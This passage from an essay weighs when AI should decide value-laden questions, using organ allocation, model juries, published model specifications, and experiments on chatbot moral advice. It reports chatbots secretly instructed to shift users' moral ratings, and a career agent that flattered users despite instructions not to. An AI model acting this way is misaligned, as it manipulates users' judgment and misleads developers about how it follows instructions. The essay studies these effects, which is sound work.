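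As Wang observes, a rule like this has already settled the trade-off by the time a liver arrives. The researchers left the hard choice, which rule to adopt, to policymakers. This combines two of the four divisions of labour. The computer removes inferior policies and people choose from the rest, then an algorithm decides each case under the values those people set. This also partly solves the problem of speed, because people can take months to choose a rule that a machine will apply in seconds.

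The measures used in such a simulation are also a matter of values. In February 2020, the network that runs organ allocation in the United States replaced its regional boundaries with circles around each donor hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports the criticism that the circles ignore population. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly empty land. Bertsimas and colleagues had already simulated circles whose size varied with the number of patients inside them.

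Planners have since worked on a single score that combines medical priority, patient biology, access to care and efficiency. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* describes using simulations to find weights that reduce deaths without increasing travel above current levels. A computer can search for those weights, but someone first has to decide that deaths should fall and travel should not rise. When the network asked for comments on the plan, one transplant centre objected that it was "handing a handful of people the ability to twist dials" and that nobody could explain it to patients (OPTN, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, 2023).

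That objection is fair for any system that turns values into weights, but it doesn't justify going back to regional boundaries, which also favoured some patients over others and made it harder to see by how much. A better response is to let more people try different weights before anyone fixes them. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a step in this direction for kidneys. Its team cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, which let them test thousands of policies, and built a website where committee members could compare the results.

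Thousands of policies are too many for a committee to discuss. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a way to shorten the list to a portfolio, a small set containing a nearly optimal policy for each of many ways of adding up people's interests. Here is an invented example with two groups of patients:

| Policy | Benefit to city patients | Benefit to rural patients | Total | Benefit to the worse-off group |
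|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Someone who wants the largest total would choose A, and someone who puts the worse-off group first would choose C. If the committee will accept anything within 10 per cent of the best result, a portfolio of B and C is enough, because B achieves 93 per cent of the highest total. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, B alone is enough, because it also gives the worse-off group 83 per cent of the most it could get. The committee would then never see the policy that treats the groups equally. A portfolio can therefore hide a conflict if whoever builds it sets the tolerance too loosely.

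Another approach is to let a jury of models vote. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives each person a reward model made from a few shared scoring functions, weighted to match that person's choices. A language model writes several different responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Unlike the jury that Wang describes, which flags a choice as hard when its members disagree, this one always produces a decision. The voting rule can determine what that decision is. In this invented example, 100 jurors rank three policies for sharing livers:

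| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | National sharing | Compromise | Local priority |
| 35 | Local priority | Compromise | National sharing |
| 20 | Compromise | Local priority | National sharing |

National sharing wins if the rule picks the policy with the most first choices. An instant run-off eliminates the compromise and transfers its 20 votes to local priority, which wins by 55 to 45. Yet the compromise would beat national sharing by 55 to 45 and local priority by 65 to 35, so a rule based on head-to-head contests would choose it. Freedman mainly uses the instant run-off because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change its result, and language models tend to write many similar responses. The drawback is that the instant run-off can eliminate an option that most jurors prefer to each rival, as it does here.

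Freedman also wants juries to change as values change. An AI system built in 1956 around its designers' values would seem repressive today, so the method adds jurors from new groups of people without retraining the scoring functions. The demonstration tests how the method works using simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. It doesn't test whether a jury of models would represent real people faithfully.

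A jury is better suited to shared decisions, such as how an online community should moderate borderline posts, than to personal ones, such as whether to leave one's mother, where the user hasn't asked for strangers to vote. For personal questions, Shapira and colleagues offer a more useful idea. They train a set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do, and suggest that a system could use the set to show several good responses when a question is contested.

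### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave and revise them from time to time. The rules below come from the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | Describe the significant views fairly and in their strongest form, giving weight to the evidence for each | Give balanced information in neutral terms, and be able to argue for a view in words that its supporters would accept |
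| The model's own opinions | Take an objective point of view by default. The model may decline to give an opinion | Don't normally volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks, the model may decline while acknowledging that it has a view |
| The user's autonomy | Don't steer users towards an agenda. The model may point out a conflict with their long-term aims, but they make the final decision | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, including when the model has concerns |

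Both documents include guidance against false balance. Under OpenAI's, the model should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Anthropic's limits the model's reticence mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. The documents differ most clearly in how the model handles its own opinions. A model that admits to having a view but won't share it is more open about possible bias than one that simply declines, although the user still can't check which side the bias favors.

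These rules on opinions mainly cover public controversies such as gun laws. Neither document forbids a model to recommend the one-year contract to someone who asks for advice about their own life, as long as that person makes the decision. Neither requires the model to work out whether a choice is hard in Chang's sense. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way.

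### Who should decide

How much to leave to a machine depends on what is at stake, whether anyone can undo the decision and whom it affects. The arguments above support a division along these lines:

| Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it affects | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | The user | Which refundable flight to book for a visit home | The model, under the user's stated preferences, or at random if none applies |
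| Low | No | The user | A cheap ticket with no refund | The model recommends and the user confirms |
| High | Partly | The user and people close to them | A one-year contract abroad | The user, after the model removes inferior options and, if asked, recommends one |
| High | Hardly | The user and people close to them | A three-year post during a parent's illness | The user, after talking to the parent. The model informs and sets out the viewpoints |
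| Moderate | Yes, on appeal | A community | Whether to remove a borderline post | A jury of models may decide first, with people hearing appeals |
| High | No, and there is no time to ask | Strangers | How a self-driving car divides risk | The machine, under published rules set by people who answer for them |
| High | The policy can change, but a transplant can't | Many people | Who receives a donated liver | A public body chooses the policy after consultation, and an algorithm applies it |

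## Checking what the answer does to the user's own judgment

Even if there are good reasons to leave a decision to the user, ending an answer with "The decision is yours" doesn't show that the user made it. The answer may still have steered them towards one option. Suppose two plural answers to the job question contain the same four options. One begins with the mother's illness and calls staying "keeping your promise", while the other begins with the career and calls staying "putting your life on hold". Both cover every viewpoint and neither recommends anything, but the same person might decide differently depending on which they read. The user can also reply, "Just tell me what to do," and get a verdict from the chatbot.

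A change of mind isn't a bad sign in itself. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, describes autonomy partly as acting on one's own beliefs and values, free from manipulation. On this account, people can rely on help as long as they still direct themselves. Someone who decides to go after learning that their mother's illness is progressing slowly has changed their mind for a reason they would accept, unlike someone who decides to go because the answer listed that option first.

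### Advice that changes people's judgments

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on moral advice from chatbots, which dates from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of these answers, along with a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 767 people who correctly identified both the advice and its source.

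Among people who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice, 63 per cent approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice in favour, and 25 per cent after advice against. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. The experiment had no group without advice, so it only compares the effects of opposite advice.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, which could be roughly true. The gap between 63 and 25 per cent suggests that about 38 people in 100 would go along with whichever advice they got, but some of them would have agreed with it anyway. Averaged over both kinds of advice, the advice would change about 19 judgments in 100. Participants' statements of what they would have judged without advice are better evidence that they underestimated its influence, because those answers still depended on which advice they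 had read.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,269 people in which some of the answers had their reasons removed. When the advice came with reasons, 70 per cent approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT advised it and 27 per cent after ChatGPT advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, not significantly different from those with reasons. A developer therefore can't assume that users will check the reasons for a recommendation before following it. But people don't ignore reasons altogether. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a later experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

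ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma, and hardly anyone ever faces such a choice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's, but not on every decision. For example, advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. ChatGPT had more influence on people who particularly feared making a wrong decision, which may well describe someone torn over a parent's care.

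### Wording and emphasis

Even an accurate answer can steer people by what it emphasises. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same correct facts but framed them in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People moved towards the chatbot's position when the frame matched their values, and tended to move away from it when the frame didn't. On the job question, a chatbot that describes an option as "self-fulfilment" might put off a user who would have liked the same option described as a way to pay for better care.

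People may not notice when a chatbot is steering them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push their rating towards the other side of the scale, and four with a control chatbot that avoided moral topics. Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and those that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts persisted two weeks later, when 47 people returned. The control ratings hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

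Very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The control ratings started near the middle, so they are an imperfect comparison. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

### Models programmed with a moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether talking to a model moves people's moral views toward the model's. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming someone, and one that favored whatever produces the greatest overall well-being.

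Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm does more good than it costs, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, it does not, so both outlooks reject it. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to calculate two separate scores from these judgments. In its usual form,

$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{outlooks agree}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{outlooks conflict})$$

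$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{outlooks conflict})}{1 - U}$$

where $U$ measures how much a person's judgments depend on outcomes, and $D$ measures how often they reject harm when outcomes don't settle the matter for them. A person who rejects nine of the ten harms when the outlooks agree and five of the ten when they conflict has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two models, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. People who talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on $D$ than the other group during the discussion session, and 0.53 higher two weeks later. People who talked to the outcome-based model scored 0.98 higher on $U$, and 0.73 higher two weeks later. These differences were large and faded only partly. But the dilemmas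 were the same each time, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. The experiment also had no comparison group that didn't use AI.

The second experiment added such a group, dividing 274 Americans into three groups in total. Compared with no AI, the rule-based model raised $D$ by 0.77 standard deviations and the outcome-based model raised $U$ by 0.67. Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including restrictions on gun ownership and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in $D$ made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the outcome-based model. These estimates assume that the change in moral outlook caused the change in policy ratings. Nobody cast a real vote, so the experiments show a lasting effect on judgments but not whether it extends to real decisions.

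In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the experiment can't rule out that AI advice lowers donations by as much as £10.

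In this experiment, the model had no instructions to push people either way, which probably explains much of the contrast with Lyu and colleagues' results. It also affirmed what people planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. A chatbot that doesn't change people's decisions may therefore just be affirming what they already planned to do.

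### Users who ask the chatbot to judge for them

In ordinary use, people often invite a chatbot's influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those in which users handed over moral judgments to Claude.

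One model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as coding help, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The table shows the criteria it used to rate value judgments and the rates Anthropic published.

| Level | What happens in the conversation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their values and offers several perspectives | All other conversations |
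| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases are rare, but 100 million conversations a day would include nearly 48,000 of them. Problems were much more common in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment. Users usually asked for the verdicts and seldom argued with them.

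The counts are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that includes rating a moderate case as severe. The criteria also place conversations with several perspectives in the "none" category, so the study can't show whether giving several perspectives protects people's judgment.

Sharma and colleagues separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that the conversation had actually distorted the user's value judgments or actions. These low ratings are unsurprising, since the signs often included expressions of regret. Still, a developer who trains a model on ratings given during the conversation could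 reward verdicts that users later regret.

### Tools that help people deliberate

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot called CONSIDER, which presents users with an opposing opinion on a divisive subject such as abortion. It draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people understand their own position better once they have seriously engaged with its opponents. CONSIDER is meant to help users become clearer about their values, whether or not they change their minds.

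Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise tools that count a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot. The same objection applies to any test of plural answers that measures only whether opinions moved. The paper describes the design and risks of CONSIDER but gives no evidence of its effects on users.

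*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of a different tool, which guides people through thinking about their careers. Participants spent four days either talking to a GPT-4o agent or answering nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of its two studies, 224 of 277 people completed the trial. Those who had used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

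The transcripts suggest a reason. Each decision appeared once on the form, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most had the most doubts at the end. The doubts could instead have led to the pressing, since people with more doubts would hesitate more. Even so, a chatbot that leaves a hard choice to the user should probably accept "I don't know yet" as an answer. The agent was also instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Developers should therefore read transcripts to check whether a chatbot follows instructions to be even-handed.

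### Comparing plural answers with verdicts

No published experiment appears to have compared plural answers with single verdicts on people's own hard choices and then followed them long enough to measure regret. Stray and colleagues compared balanced and one-sided answers, but measured approval rather than regret. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) studied people's personal decisions, but both versions of the assistant it compared avoided telling people what to do.

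*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It involved 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as changing jobs or staying put. Participants talked to animated versions of themselves, 30 years older, who had supposedly taken one of the options. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet the self who took the first option, the one who took the second, both, or both plus a third who had taken an option the system suggested. A control group thought the decision over without AI.

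Each group had about 38 people. Of those who met both selves, 34.2 per cent changed their preferred option, compared with 10.8 per cent of the control group. Meeting only one self also seemed to move people towards that self's option, but those differences fell just short of statistical significance. When the system suggested a third option, eight people (20 per cent) chose it, while one person in the control group (2.7 per cent) moved to an option outside their original two. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much their sense of conflict or control over the decision changed.

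Showing people both sides therefore doesn't guarantee that they keep their original view, and adding a compromise such as the one-year contract may itself influence them. But an avatar describing a happy future is very different from a paragraph of text that includes each option's drawbacks. The researchers measured choices straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether people acted on their choices or regretted them.

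### A test that a developer could run

A developer could fill this gap with a randomised trial. Participants would be adults with a real decision to make in the next month and two options that they consider acceptable. The trial should exclude medical emergencies and any choice that could put someone in danger. After asking everyone the same questions about their situation, the chatbot would give each person one of three answers, chosen at random:

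- a verdict with reasons
- a plural answer
- the same plural answer followed by a recommendation

To measure steering, the developer should also randomise which option the verdict or recommendation favours, and which option comes first in the plural answer. If 60 per cent of people choose an option when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, the order has shifted the result by 10 percentage points. This method works even if users don't notice the influence. The developer should tell participants that the study varies its advice before they agree to take part, and the chatbot should give only honest reasons.

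| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the answer | The option the person favours, their reasons, and how well it fits what matters most to them, from 0 to 100 |
| Straight after | The same three things, and how much they think the answer influenced them |
| Four weeks later | What they decided or did, their reasons, the same rating of fit, and any regret |

The written reasons matter because people are poor judges of how thoroughly they have reflected. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and Hung, 2025) introduces a way to score how many aspects of a decision someone considers and how fully they develop each one. People rated their own reflections as broader and deeper than the scores indicated.

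If the main outcome is the rating of fit after four weeks, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,(1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the first and last ratings. The two $z$ values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the developer accepts. The calculation goes as follows:

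1. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 5 points would matter. Then $d = 5/20 = 0.25$.
2. Three groups allow three comparisons, so the developer divides the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm by three. This gives $z_{\alpha} = 2.394$. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference gives $z_{\beta} = 0.842$.
3. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, first and final donations had a correlation of about 0.83, but they were only minutes apart. Over four weeks, 0.5 is a more cautious assumption.
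4. The formula then gives $2 \times 10.47 \times 0.75 / 0.0625$, or 252 people per group after rounding up.
5. Lyu and colleagues lost 21 per cent of their participants over three weeks, and the career trial lost 19 per cent. Allowing for 20 per cent, the developer should recruit $252/0.8 = 315$ people per group, or 945 in total.

Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. Steering is also harder to measure than the rating of fit. With 252 people per group, half of whom see each option first, the estimate of steering would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That would detect an effect as large as the one Krügel and colleagues found, but not a small effect of order. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,540 people per group.

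Some people who get the plural answer will ask the chatbot to choose for them. The developer should decide in advance how the chatbot will respond, record how often this happens and keep these people in their original group for the analysis. Excluding them would remove the users who most wanted a verdict, which might make plural answers look better than they are.
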